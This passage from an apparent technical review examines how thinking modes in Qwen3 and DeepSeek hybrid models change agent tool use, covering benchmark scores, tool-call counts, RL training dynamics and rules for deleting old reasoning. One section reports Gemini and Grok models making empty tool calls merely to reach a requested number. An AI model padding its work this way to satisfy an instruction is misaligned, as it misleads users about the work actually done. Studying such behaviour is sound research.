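| 30B-A3B | 58.1 | 72.7 | 14.6 | 448 | 5,217 |
| 32B | 61.6 | 67.6 | 6.0 | 468 | 4,735 |
| 235B-A22B | 67.7 | Not tested | – | 527 | – |

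Thinking helped all five models that Roig tested in both modes, but it used 10 to 14 times as many output tokens. These models gained more from thinking than V4-Pro did on agent tasks, perhaps because they are much smaller and had less agent training.

The gain for the 32B model is the least certain. Without thinking, it scored 61.6 on AMD hardware, 59.7 on Intel hardware and 63.7 in a version with less precise weights. Those scores differ by up to four points, not much less than the six points it gained from thinking. Roig also used various versions of the serving program vLLM, which Qwen had warned could drop earlier reasoning from the conversation. If that happened here, the thinking scores are too low.

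The older Qwen2.5-72B, which has no thinking mode, scored 71.1. Roig writes at one point that no original Qwen3 model beat it, but his results show Qwen3-30B-A3B slightly ahead in thinking mode, at 72.7. The other hybrids scored lower in the modes he tested. In Qwen's published results, even Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-72B on BFCL, so a lead on one tool-use test may not carry over to another.

The July 2025 models, which Qwen trained only for non-thinking use, did much better. The new 4B model scored 59.9, higher than the original in either mode, and used about 900 tokens per task. The new 235B model scored 88.2, which is 20.5 points above the original in non-thinking mode and a larger gain than any hybrid in the test got from thinking. New training can evidently improve a non-thinking agent more than turning on thinking does, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating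 the modes.

The averages also hide large changes in both directions. Roig reports Qwen3-14B's results for each task, with 240 attempts per task over the eight runs.

| Qwen3-14B, correct answers | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Three spreadsheet tasks (720 attempts) | 1 | 335 |
| Finding words by their position in a text (240) | 0 | 103 |
| A simple database query (240) | 47 | 205 |
| One of the file-handling tasks (240) | 230 | 144 |
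| One of the text-extraction tasks (240) | 225 | 159 |

Thinking mode raised the model's success rate on spreadsheet tasks from almost zero to 47%. It also made the model much worse at a file-handling task that it completed almost every time without thinking. A user who chooses a mode by its average score could easily pick the wrong one for a particular job.

### Similar scores from opposite habits

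All these scores measure ability in a given mode and scaffold, not how inclined the model is to call tools. Qwen3-14B's zero on the word-finding task could mean that it never ran code or that it ran faulty code every time.

Roig did count how often other models ran Python on this task. Models almost never succeed by counting words themselves, so they need to run code.

| Word-finding task | Ran Python | Correct when it did | Overall score |
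|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 63.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | 59% | 97.9% | 57.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and the newer Qwen3 have almost the same overall score. Qwen2.5-72B nearly always used the right tool but often wrote bad code, while Qwen3 wrote excellent code but used code on only 59% of the tasks. When Qwen3's code ran without printing anything, the tool returned "Code executed successfully with no output", and the model sometimes treated the tool as broken and tried to count the words itself.

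These are two different models, but two modes of one model could differ in the same way. V3.2's two modes score 72.1 and 73.1 on SWE-bench Verified, which is equally consistent with identical behaviour and with one mode running twice as many tests as the other. Even a large gap, such as the one on MCP-Mark, doesn't show which mode made more tool calls.

### Forcing an agent to use a "think" tool

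Researchers can also make a model reason before it acts by giving it a tool for private notes. The tool only adds the notes to the model's context, where the user can't see them. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made five models use such a tool before every step of simulated customer-service conversations covering shops, airlines and a phone assistant.

Forcing the tool lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and setting. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 71.0% to 63.5% on the shop tasks and barely changed in the other two settings. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row on a shop task fell further, from 59.7% to 46.1%.

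Li and colleagues suggest that the agents noted useful facts privately but didn't pass them on. In one example, a customer wants to remove a garden hose from an order, but the shop can only cancel whole orders. GPT-4o without the tool explained this, and the customer decided to keep the hose. With the tool, it didn't mention the restriction, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

To test the explanation, the researchers rewound failed conversations to the customer's last decision before the agent changed any records, then added the missing facts to the agent's message. This corrected the agent's first change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only padded the message to make it longer. The missing facts mattered, but they account for only a minority of the failures. For V3.1 on the shop tasks, adding the facts fixed fewer whole conversations than padding did (11.6% against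 25.9%), which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. A prompt telling the agent to share relevant facts worked better, bringing V3.1 back to 68.7% on those tasks.

These results don't measure the effect of a thinking mode. V3.1 officially supported ordinary tool calls only in non-thinking mode, so it probably ran in that mode both with and without the extra tool. The tool also lengthens the tool list and adds a compulsory call at every step. V3.1 may never have been trained to use it, whereas in thinking mode a model reasons in a format its developers trained it to use. On τ²-bench, which also simulates customer service, V3.2 scored 3.1 points higher with its thinking mode on.

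## Does thinking make a model call tools more or less often

In experiments that count tool calls, Qwen models usually make fewer with thinking on. Researchers have to count the calls because a model can succeed equally often in both modes while calling tools at very different rates.

That result has two possible explanations. Reasoning may replace tool calls, so that the model works out or guesses an answer it should have looked up. Or it may remove wasted calls, such as searches for facts the model already knows or requests for tools that don't exist. If the first explanation is right, calls should fall even on tasks that need a tool, whereas under the second they should fall only on tasks where a tool would not help.

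### Counting calls by a Qwen3 orchestrator

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent built from several copies of Qwen3-8B. An orchestrator plans the task and gives jobs to three sub-agents, which search the web, write and run Python code, or read attached files. The orchestrator works from a short record of the steps taken so far. The researchers turned thinking on for the orchestrator only, for the sub-agents only, for both, or for neither.

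When thinking was on for the orchestrator only, average tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, and average turns fell from 3.6 to 2.0. These averages seem to describe only GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, rather than all five benchmarks in the study, because the system without thinking made 447 calls on GAIA's 165 questions, or 2.7 per question. Tool use on the other benchmarks changed by very different amounts.

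| Benchmark (questions) | Tool calls, orchestrator thinking off → on | Score, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165) | 447 → about 180 | 12.7 → 23.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (198) | 72 → 5 | 42.4 → 58.6 |
| AIME, competition maths (60) | fell to 0 | 20.0 → 55.0 |
| MuSiQue, facts from several documents (200) | between 259 and 329 in every configuration | 11.0 → 14.0 |

Tool calls fell most on questions the model could answer by reasoning. Reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and on MuSiQue the system kept searching in every configuration. On GPQA, making fewer calls probably did little harm. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B scored 44.9 with no tools and 42.4 with the sub-agents, so access to tools had slightly lowered its score.

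The scaffold also contributed to the higher scores, so they don't prove that the missing calls were useless. On AIME, the thinking orchestrator made no calls and scored 55.0, while the same model thinking on its own scored 36.7. Without the record of earlier steps, the orchestrator also scored 36.7. Much of the improvement therefore came from that record rather than from better tool choice.

Turning thinking on for the sub-agents alone raised the number of calls on GAIA from 447 to 483. Thinking reduced calls only when it was on for the orchestrator, which decides when to use a sub-agent.

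Without thinking, the orchestrator wasted its calls on a GAIA question that asks what Teal'c, a character in the television series Stargate SG-1, replies to "Isn't that hot?" in a YouTube clip. It requested a tool named video_analysis, which the system did not have, got an empty result, and kept requesting it until it had used all 15 turns without answering. With thinking, it noticed that the tool did not exist, ran one web search and found the reply, "Extremely".

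On this question, thinking cut the number of calls from 15 to 1, which would not change the share of tasks with at least one call. Loops like this have a large effect on the average number of calls. Calls on GAIA fell by about 265 in total, and preventing 19 such loops, on fewer than one question in eight, would explain the whole fall. Thinking may have led the orchestrator to make fewer calls in general, or it may mainly have stopped a few runaway loops.

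### Three ways thinking went wrong

Żywot and colleagues also found questions on which thinking made the result worse. In one, the thinking orchestrator did a computation in its reasoning and reached a confident wrong answer without running the code tool, which the non-thinking orchestrator had used correctly. In another, it wrote a search query to confirm an existing assumption about part of the question, while the non-thinking orchestrator sent a neutral query and succeeded at the first attempt. In the last, it concluded in its reasoning that an online document would be inaccessible and returned a disclaimer without searching.

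Counting calls would reveal the skipped tool and the abandoned search, but not the query skewed by prior knowledge, since both modes searched. Prior knowledge can also improve a query when it points towards the right answer. Another GAIA question asks which type of model two studies of customer retention had in common. Without thinking, the orchestrator sent a generic query and picked the first plausible answer, "discrete time". With thinking, it used its prior knowledge that Fader, one of the researchers, works on probabilistic models of customer behaviour to write a narrower query, and found the right answer, "beta geometric".

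A similar effect may explain a result in *ToolSearcher* (2026), which tests how well models find the right tools in a large collection. Turning on thinking lowered the F1 score for tool selection in three hybrid models, from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B. *ToolSearcher* suggests that reasoning added ideas that weren't in the request, which led the search away from the required function. F1 falls when a model picks wrong tools or misses right ones, so it doesn't show whether the thinking models selected too many tools or too few.

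### Tools that give the answer outright

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports the largest fall in tool calls. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions about molecules, such as how many heavy atoms one contains, and about graphs, which are networks of linked points. For each question, the model could call a tool that returned the answer directly.

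| Share of attempts with at least one call | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 84% | 12% |
| Graphs | 81% | 18% |

The calls that disappeared on the molecule questions can hardly have been waste. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B got 92% of these questions right with tools and 52% when it reasoned in ordinary text without them. After a call, it was right at least 97% of the time. If c is the share of attempts with a call, overall accuracy is

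accuracy = c · (accuracy with a call) + (1 − c) · (accuracy without a call)

If thinking mode calls a tool on 12% of questions (c = 0.12) and is right 98% of the time after a call, it would need to answer about 91% of the remaining questions correctly without a tool to match non-thinking mode's 92%. That would be a large improvement on 52%.

The experiment's limit of 2,048 thinking tokens probably exaggerates the fall in tool calls. On molecule questions without tools, that limit cut off 84% of the model's reasoning, so some of the missing calls may come from attempts in which the model ran out of tokens before deciding whether to call a tool. Quadrupling the token budget for non-thinking mode barely changed its call rate, but thinking mode needs far more tokens.

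The model also had to write its calls as lines of plain text. When the researchers used Qwen3's own tool-call format instead, non-thinking mode called a tool on every molecule question. Thinking mode might also call tools more often in the format it was trained on, so these figures may not apply to an ordinary agent.

Rewording the molecule questions also changed the call rate, which varied by 43 percentage points in non-thinking mode across five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. The 72-point difference between the modes is larger, but a comparison based on a single wording could easily get its size wrong.

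### Separating needed calls from needless ones

The total number of tool calls doesn't show which calls thinking removed. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted two kinds of error separately for Qwen3-4B: calling a tool when none of those available was suitable, and answering without a call when the model should have used a suitable tool. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and repeated the test with three system prompts: a neutral one, a terse "guarded" one, and an emphatic "directive" one that included the words "MUST NOT call".

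| System prompt | Needless calls, thinking off | Needless calls, thinking on | Missed calls, thinking off | Missed calls, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Neutral | 29.7% | 0.7% | 17.3% | 19.1% |
| Directive | 26.0% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 20.2% |

Thinking made Qwen3-4B somewhat more reluctant to call tools and much better at telling when one applied. Under every prompt, it almost eliminated needless calls but increased missed ones. Ke and colleagues describe this as a bias towards abstaining, but a bias alone would reduce the odds of a call by roughly the same factor whether or not the model had a suitable tool. Under the neutral prompt, thinking divided the odds of a needless call by about 60 and the odds of a needed call by only 1.1. The factors were 87 and 1.6 under the directive prompt, and 27 and 6.5 under the guarded one. Factors based on rates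 below 1% are very rough, but the gap is too wide for that to affect this conclusion.

Which mode makes fewer errors depends on the share of tasks that need a tool. If a missed call and a needless call do equal harm, thinking mode does better under the guarded prompt when fewer than 72% of tasks need a tool. The threshold is 80% for the directive prompt and 94% for the neutral one. An agent that needs a tool at nearly every step could therefore do worse with thinking on.

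However, the near-disappearance of needless calls is less impressive than it looks. In a separate test without thinking, Qwen3-4B made a call in 53% of cases where the prompt supplied no tools, but in only 1% of cases where it supplied one unsuitable tool. Most of its needless calls were thus requests for tools it hadn't been given, like the video tool in the Teal'c example. Thinking seems very good at preventing this mistake, but it might do much less to stop a model from searching for a fact it already knows.

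*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) tests models on requests for which the available tool is irrelevant. Thinking substantially reduced the rate of wrong calls, from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B, but both models still called the irrelevant tool on about three in ten requests. Thinking mode also used considerably more computation.

These three Qwen3 models all inherited their modes from the flagships, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Ke and colleagues also cite *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin and others, 2026), which has an opposite finding in its subtitle, that enhancing reasoning "amplifies tool hallucination".

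The separate counts suggest that thinking removes wasted calls but also replaces some useful ones with reasoning. This replacement is strongest when the model can attempt the tool's job in words, such as counting atoms or doing a calculation, and weakest when the answer depends on outside facts, as on MuSiQue. Some of the replacement is harmless, because a model that solves an AIME problem by reasoning doesn't need the code tool. Ke and colleagues labelled a call as missed whenever the model had a suitable tool and didn't use it, so a few of the misses in thinking mode may be tasks the model could do unaided.

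Calls are harder to label in long tasks, because a call may help only through something the agent does ten steps later. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a graph of the evidence behind each result to calculate what share of the calls in a successful run can be credited with contributing to the result. The paper applies this measure to 27 models on 191 tasks. Applying it to both modes of one hybrid model could show whether thinking removes only the uncredited calls.

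### Calls the model planned but never made

A software fault can also cause a model to omit a tool call. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that extracts information from technical datasheets and must submit each result through a tool. With thinking on, 23% of Qwen3.6-27B's attempts ended in an error. The model planned the submission inside its think block, then ended its turn without writing the call. The paper traces this to how vLLM, the serving program, handled the chat template in thinking mode.

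Turning thinking off cut the error rate about tenfold, roughly halved the time per task and did not change the accuracy of the extracted information. The only error left in three runs of 25 claims was of the opposite kind, with the agent calling tools until it ran out of turns.

In a log of tool calls, such a run looks the same as one in which the model decided it didn't need a tool. When a model makes that decision, the think block usually includes it, but here the think block contained a plan for the missing call. Researchers who find fewer calls in thinking mode should read a sample of the reasoning before concluding that the model decides to use tools less often.

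### How training can make a reasoning model avoid tools

RL studies also address this problem, but they compare different models, or one model at different stages of training, so they don't show how switching modes affects a finished model.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to solve problems with tools and found two styles of tool use. Reactive models think briefly and call tools often, while deliberative models think for longer and make fewer calls. They call these styles "modes", although no switch selects them. The strongest models were deliberative, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. Reactive models had much lower success rates.

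This fits the idea that thinking removes wasted calls, but success here means only that the call ran without error, and such a call can still contribute nothing to the answer. The better models were also trained differently from the weaker ones, so longer thinking may have been as much a sign of good training as a cause of good results.

The same study contains the clearest case of a model reasoning instead of calling tools. The researchers started RL from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which always reasons before it answers. It scored well from the beginning but rarely called a tool, and its average number of calls fell to zero during training, even though the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each call, up to a limit. A likely reason is that the training used GRPO, which only compares attempts with each other. If no attempt contains a call, none earns the bonus, so the bonus has no effect on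 training.

Those missing calls would have been useful. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on examples of tool use before RL, it called tools actively during RL and performed much better, but it only matched a model that had started without long reasoning. They think the fine-tuned model had to unlearn some of its old behaviour while learning the new one. They also note that long-reasoning models do use search engines when a question requires knowledge they lack, which is consistent with the difference between AIME and MuSiQue in the orchestrator study.

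### The thinking-acting gap

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same reluctance in Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a family of models that read both images and text and always reason. The models could run Python, search the web or zoom in on part of an image. About 27% of attempts used a tool at the start of RL, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% throughout training with GRPO.

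The starting rate of tool calls came from the fine-tuning before RL, which used 64,000 correct examples, about a quarter of them with a tool call. RL then failed to raise the rate because the attempts with tool calls on a question were often all wrong. This happened on about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool. Attempts without tools were all wrong on about 25% of the questions where the model made such attempts.

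The version of GRPO used here divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two attempts use a tool and fail, while three of the other six succeed. The mean reward is 0.375, so the two attempts with tools get an advantage of about −0.77 and each success gets +1.29. Training makes those tool calls less likely and answering without tools more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. In both cases, training does not reinforce the tool calls, even on questions where a better call might have helped.

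The attempts in a small group are more likely to all fail by chance. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time, and six would all fail less than 2% of the time. The difference between 40% and 25% therefore doesn't show that using a tool is riskier, although the effect on training is the same whatever the cause.

Kang and colleagues call the underlying imbalance the "thinking-acting gap". A model controls every token of its reasoning and can correct itself as it goes, but a small mistake in a tool call, such as a wrongly indented line of Python, can ruin the result. Developers have also trained reasoning models far more on thinking than on acting.

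Their fix, AXPO, trains the model more on the tool call itself. When every attempt that uses a tool fails, AXPO keeps the reasoning from one of them up to the start of the call, then generates several new calls and continuations. If one succeeds, training rewards both that continuation and the reasoning that led to it. To limit computation, AXPO starts with the calls where the model's confidence was lowest and caps the extra attempts at a set fraction.

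Continuing from a point where the model has already begun a tool call is efficient because every new attempt uses a tool. Suppose the model uses tools on 30% of fresh attempts and a fifth of those succeed. If continuations also succeed a fifth of the time, the chance of getting at least one successful attempt with a tool is 22% from four fresh attempts and 59% from four continuations.

The method works only if the same reasoning can lead to different tool calls. To test this, the researchers generated sixteen calls after the same reasoning, and the calls fell into about three groups with different meanings. Even in thinking mode, then, the written reasoning does not fully determine what the model does next.

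With AXPO, the share of attempts that used a tool rose by 28 percentage points during training. The 8B model averaged 62.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 60.5 when trained with GRPO. The gain was largest on tests of fine visual detail, where zooming in matters most, and smallest on reasoning tests. This suggests that the GRPO-trained model had been calling tools too rarely, though AXPO also improved the calls themselves.

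Rewarding the model for each tool call did not improve its average score. On four of the benchmarks, GRPO averaged 51.9, GRPO with a bonus for each call 50.8, and GRPO with a penalty for calls 46.0. Doubling the number of attempts raised the average only to 52.4, while AXPO reached 53.9 with far fewer extra attempts. Before RL began, DeepSeek addressed the same shortage of successful examples with a cold-start prompt for V3.2 that asked for early Python calls during the reasoning.

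### The overthinking study of 2025

The idea that reasoning models think when they should act is older than the hybrid models. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 4,000 runs from 19 models on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment.

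Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each run from 0 to 10 without being told whether the fix had worked. It looked for three patterns: planning at length while doing little, sending several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, and ending the task based on a prediction. To check the scores, four experts rated 20 of the runs, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's.

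Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. The score also helped to pick out good runs. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of bugs at low reasoning effort, and running it twice and keeping the run with the lower score raised this to 27.3%.

The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between them. When the study varied the amount of reasoning in a single model, o1, the result went the other way, with the overthinking score falling from 2.8 at low effort to 2.4 at high effort. That difference is small compared with the spread of about 3 points within each setting, but it does not support the idea that more reasoning leads to less use of feedback. DeepSeek-R1 also scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first.

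How the model called tools had a larger effect. When o1 at high effort used its native function-calling format instead of plain text, its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The researchers doubted that the format alone could explain such a large gain, because native function calling raised o1's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks only from 36% to 41%.

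The overthinking score can't serve as a tool-call rate because it rises both when a model acts too little and when it sends too many actions at once. Later work used counts instead. The 2026 studies of Qwen3 changed only the mode, using the same weights, and checked whether each task needed a tool. They confirm that reasoning sometimes replaces a necessary call. They also show that a model that thinks first makes far fewer calls that could never have helped, a benefit the earlier study was not designed to detect.

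### Asking for more tool calls

A prompt can also make a model reason less and act more. In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold for coding agents and used it to collect about 154,000 runs from 38 models. They wanted each model to reason just enough to choose its next step and then test its ideas with tools, because a model that reasons for too long starts making assumptions about the code that it could have checked.

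No single prompt achieved this for every model family. Claude models responded well when asked for a number of tool calls, such as more than 50, and the exact number didn't matter much. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the number. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for them.

These observations compare model families, so they don't show how a hybrid model's two modes would respond to the same instruction. They do show that a prompt can make a model call tools more often without gathering more information. An experiment that used such a prompt to make up for missing calls in thinking mode would have to check what the extra calls contained.

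## How long the model keeps working

After each tool result, an agent either takes another step or stops, depending partly on what record of its work remains in its context. In thinking mode, the chat template determines how much of the agent's earlier reasoning stays there.

### Three rules for old reasoning

DeepSeek's rule for deleting old reasoning has changed twice since R1. An invented conversation shows the differences. A user asks for the cheapest train from Paris to Lyon on Friday. In its first think block (A), the model plans to check two ticket sites and add the booking fees, then it searches the first site. In block B it notes that the €48 price excludes the fee, and it searches the second site. In block C it compares the two prices, and then it answers. The user asks, "What about Saturday?", and the model writes block D and searches again.

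The table lists the earlier blocks that the model can still read at each point.

| What has just arrived | R1's rule | V3.2's rule | V4's rule with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the first site | none | A | A |
| Result from the second site | none | A, B | A, B |
| The question about Saturday | none | none | A, B, C |
| First result for Saturday | none | D | A, B, C, D |

R1's rule deletes reasoning as soon as the next round of messages arrives. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, applying this rule to tool calls wasted many tokens, because the model had to reason through the whole problem again after every call. V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning as long as only tool results arrive, and deletes it when the user writes again. The tool calls and their results stay in the context either way. When the user asks about Saturday, the context still contains the price of €48 but not the model's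 note that the fee was missing.

V4 keeps all its reasoning in conversations that use tools. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that V3.2's rule still made the model rebuild its understanding of a task at every user message, and that V4's million-token window leaves room to avoid this. Chats without tools still follow V3.2's rule.

Losing reasoning could make a run shorter or longer. An agent that loses its plan to check a second site may stop after the first, while one that loses its record of ruling out a site may search there again. Non-thinking mode avoids both problems because it has no think blocks to lose. In a conversation with many user messages, any difference between V3.2's two modes may therefore partly reflect thinking mode's repeated loss of reasoning.

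Researchers can build the same handicap into an experiment. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tests models that pursue a goal over a long conversation. Its thinking condition leaves earlier reasoning out of later requests, so the model has to work out its strategy again at every turn. The paper compares this with a format that runs the conversation through native tool calls. If the other speaker's replies came back as tool results, V3.2's rule would preserve the reasoning, even though the conversation was the same.

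### Scaffolds that send tool results as user messages

Terminus and Roo Code, two scaffolds for coding agents, return tool results as user messages, so V3.2 loses its reasoning after every step, as it would under R1's rule.

DeepSeek V4 should keep its reasoning across user messages, but only when the template recognises that the conversation uses tools. DeepSeek warns that this may not happen with scaffolds like Terminus, in which case V4 drops its old reasoning as it would in an ordinary chat.

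DeepSeek recommends non-thinking mode for these scaffolds with both models. To see why, suppose an agent needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning to form a plan and 200 to update it at each of the next 29 steps. If the template keeps the reasoning, the agent writes 7,800 tokens in total. If the template deletes the reasoning after each step and the agent has to form the plan again every time, it writes 60,000. A non-thinking agent can write the plan once in its visible output and refer to it for the rest of the run.

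Even a scaffold that uses tool messages properly can trigger the deletion by accident. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) traced the prompts of OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant agent. OpenClaw returns tool results in tool messages, but it also wakes the model with "heartbeat" signals sent as user messages. Under V3.2's rule, a heartbeat would delete the reasoning so far, even though no person had written anything.

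Developers may also implement the rules wrongly. Peleg Pelc and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's written description and diagrams do not fully specify how to put its contexts together.

There is little evidence on how much the lost reasoning matters. DeepSeek published no test comparing the different rules on one model. V3.2 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified in different scaffolds, including Roo Code. DeepSeek does not specify whether thinking was on, but if it was, deleting the reasoning had almost no effect on the Roo Code score.

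Peleg Pelc and colleagues tested the effect more directly on a simple tool-using agent from the MINT benchmark. Removing the reasoning from the agent's history lowered its performance on reasoning tasks and slightly raised it on code tasks. A coding agent may need its old reasoning less because it can reread the files and run the tests again. This fits V3.2's steady scores on bug fixing. However, the experiment measured success, so it doesn't show whether removing the reasoning made the agent take more or fewer steps.

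### When a run fills the context

Preserved reasoning also takes up context space that later steps may need. When V3.2's redundant self-checking overran its 128,000-token context window, the run ended while the model was still working, whether or not it was about to finish.

On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, V3.2 exceeded its context window on more than 20% of the questions. DeepSeek tried several ways of making room once a run had used 80% of the window, or about 102,000 tokens.

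| Strategy | What happens at 80% of the window | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The run continues to the limit | 51.4 |
| Summary | A summary replaces the history and the run restarts | up to 60.2 |
| Discard-all | The agent loses its entire tool-call history | 67.6 |

DeepSeek also tried deleting only the first three quarters of the tool-call history. With summaries, runs averaged 364 steps, and DeepSeek considered the method inefficient. Discarding the whole history worked better. DeepSeek doesn't explain why, but starting with an empty history may let the agent try a different approach instead of carrying over a mistaken assumption from a summary.

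The 16.2-point gain is a little puzzling. If 20% of the questions overran and all of them failed, the model answered about 64% of the rest correctly. To gain 16.2 points with discard-all, it would have had to solve 81% of the questions that overran, which are presumably the hardest. More likely, well over 20% of the questions overran, or resetting at 80% of the window also helped some runs that would have fitted within it but still failed.

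DeepSeek also tried running several independent attempts at each question and keeping the one with the fewest steps. This method scored about as well as discard-all but used many more steps in total. This suggests that a short run on a BrowseComp question is more likely to be right than a long one. An agent that has searched for hundreds of steps may have missed a useful lead early on. The context limit may also explain part of the effect, since the shortest attempt is the least likely to exceed it.

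Changing how the scaffold handled a full context let the agent take many more steps with the same weights and questions. DeepSeek did not repeat the test in non-thinking mode, where runs might fill the context window more slowly.

### Asking for maximum effort

V4's Think Max prompt is the Think High prompt with an added instruction. It sets the reasoning effort to "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and requires the model to break the problem down, test its logic against edge cases and hostile scenarios, and write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis.

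The instruction does not mention tools, searches or tests. A coding agent could follow it by reasoning about edge cases in its think block or by running a test for each one, but only the tests would add steps. The lighter length penalty in this mode's training may also have led the model to associate the instruction with longer runs.

Moving from High to Max raised V4-Flash's BrowseComp score by 19.7 points, from 53.5 to 73.2. On Terminal Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, it gained less than half a point. An agent does better on BrowseComp if it keeps searching after several failures, so greater persistence is a plausible explanation. But the larger V4-Pro gained only 3.0 points on BrowseComp, from 80.4 to 83.4, perhaps because it already searched well enough at High. DeepSeek doesn't report how many steps either model used.

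### A scale from 1 to 100

V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, replaces the named modes with a number. A line at the start of the system prompt gives a reasoning effort from 1 to 100, with the note that "higher values request more thorough reasoning". DeepSeek's public API offers three settings: low (50), high (75) and max (100).

During RL, the model attempted each training problem several times at each of a few effort levels. DeepSeek added a length penalty to the reward:

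r_len = −min{ C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm }

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm a reference length, b the effort level and C_max the largest possible deduction. The strength of the penalty falls exponentially as the effort rises:

k(b) = k0 · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

At the lowest effort level used in training, b_min, the penalty has its full strength, k0. Raising the effort by τ divides the penalty by e (about 2.7). Training compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same problem and effort level, so the model learns a suitable length for each level.

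This example uses the invented values k0 = 0.4, b_min = 25, τ = 25 and L_norm = 10,000, with a reward of 1 for success. It assumes that the chance of solving a problem after ℓ reasoning tokens is 0.9 · (1 − exp(−ℓ/5,000)), so more reasoning always helps, but by less and less. The best length is where one more token raises the chance of success by as much as it raises the penalty.

| Effort | k(b) | Gain in success needed to justify 2,000 more tokens | Best length in tokens | Chance of success |
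|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 8.0 points | 7,500 | 70% |
| 50 | 0.147 | 2.9 points | 12,500 | 83% |
| 75 | 0.054 | 1.1 points | 17,500 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.4 points | 22,500 | 89% |

Each increase of 25 in effort adds 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek chose an exponential penalty so that the preferred length would rise linearly with effort, which happens if the benefit of reasoning also decays exponentially. The first extra 5,000 tokens raise the chance of success by about 13 percentage points, but the last 5,000 raise it by less than 2.

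The penalty counts only reasoning tokens. At low effort, an agent can therefore reduce the penalty by running a test whose result it might otherwise have predicted in its think block. A strict penalty could lead to runs with more steps but less reasoning.

The limit on the deduction, C_max, could also weaken the pressure to stop. If C_max is 0.6 in the invented example, the penalty stops growing after 15,000 reasoning tokens at effort 25 and after about 300,000 at effort 100. A long agent run at low effort might reach the limit early. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* does not give the values used in training, but DeepSeek acknowledges that its derivation no longer applies once the deduction reaches the limit.

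### What the extra effort bought

DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash at effort levels from 25 to 100. The agent tests were DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Gain | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tests of reasoning and knowledge (average) | 67.1 | 76.3 | 9.2 | 28% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 8.2 | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 8.2 | 47% |

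The gains required about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Reasoning tests and agent tasks appear to benefit about equally, whereas V4-Pro gained far more from thinking on competition maths than on agent work. But more than half of the average gain on the eight tests comes from one very hard maths test, MathArena Apex, where the score rose from 25.3 to 65.6. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it rose by only 1.3 points. V4.1-Flash reasons even at effort 25, so these results don't show what happens when thinking is turned off.

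Efforts of 60 to 80 gave nearly all the accuracy of the maximum with less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, for only marginal gains. That increase is much steeper than expected from DeepSeek's straight-line model. If length rose evenly to 2.5 times its starting value between 25 and 100, going from 75 to 100 would lengthen runs by only a quarter. One possible reason is that the straight-line model treats a run as a single stretch of reasoning, while a real agent can also take extra turns. DeepSeek mentions differences in the number of turns as one reason actual lengths may differ from the prediction.

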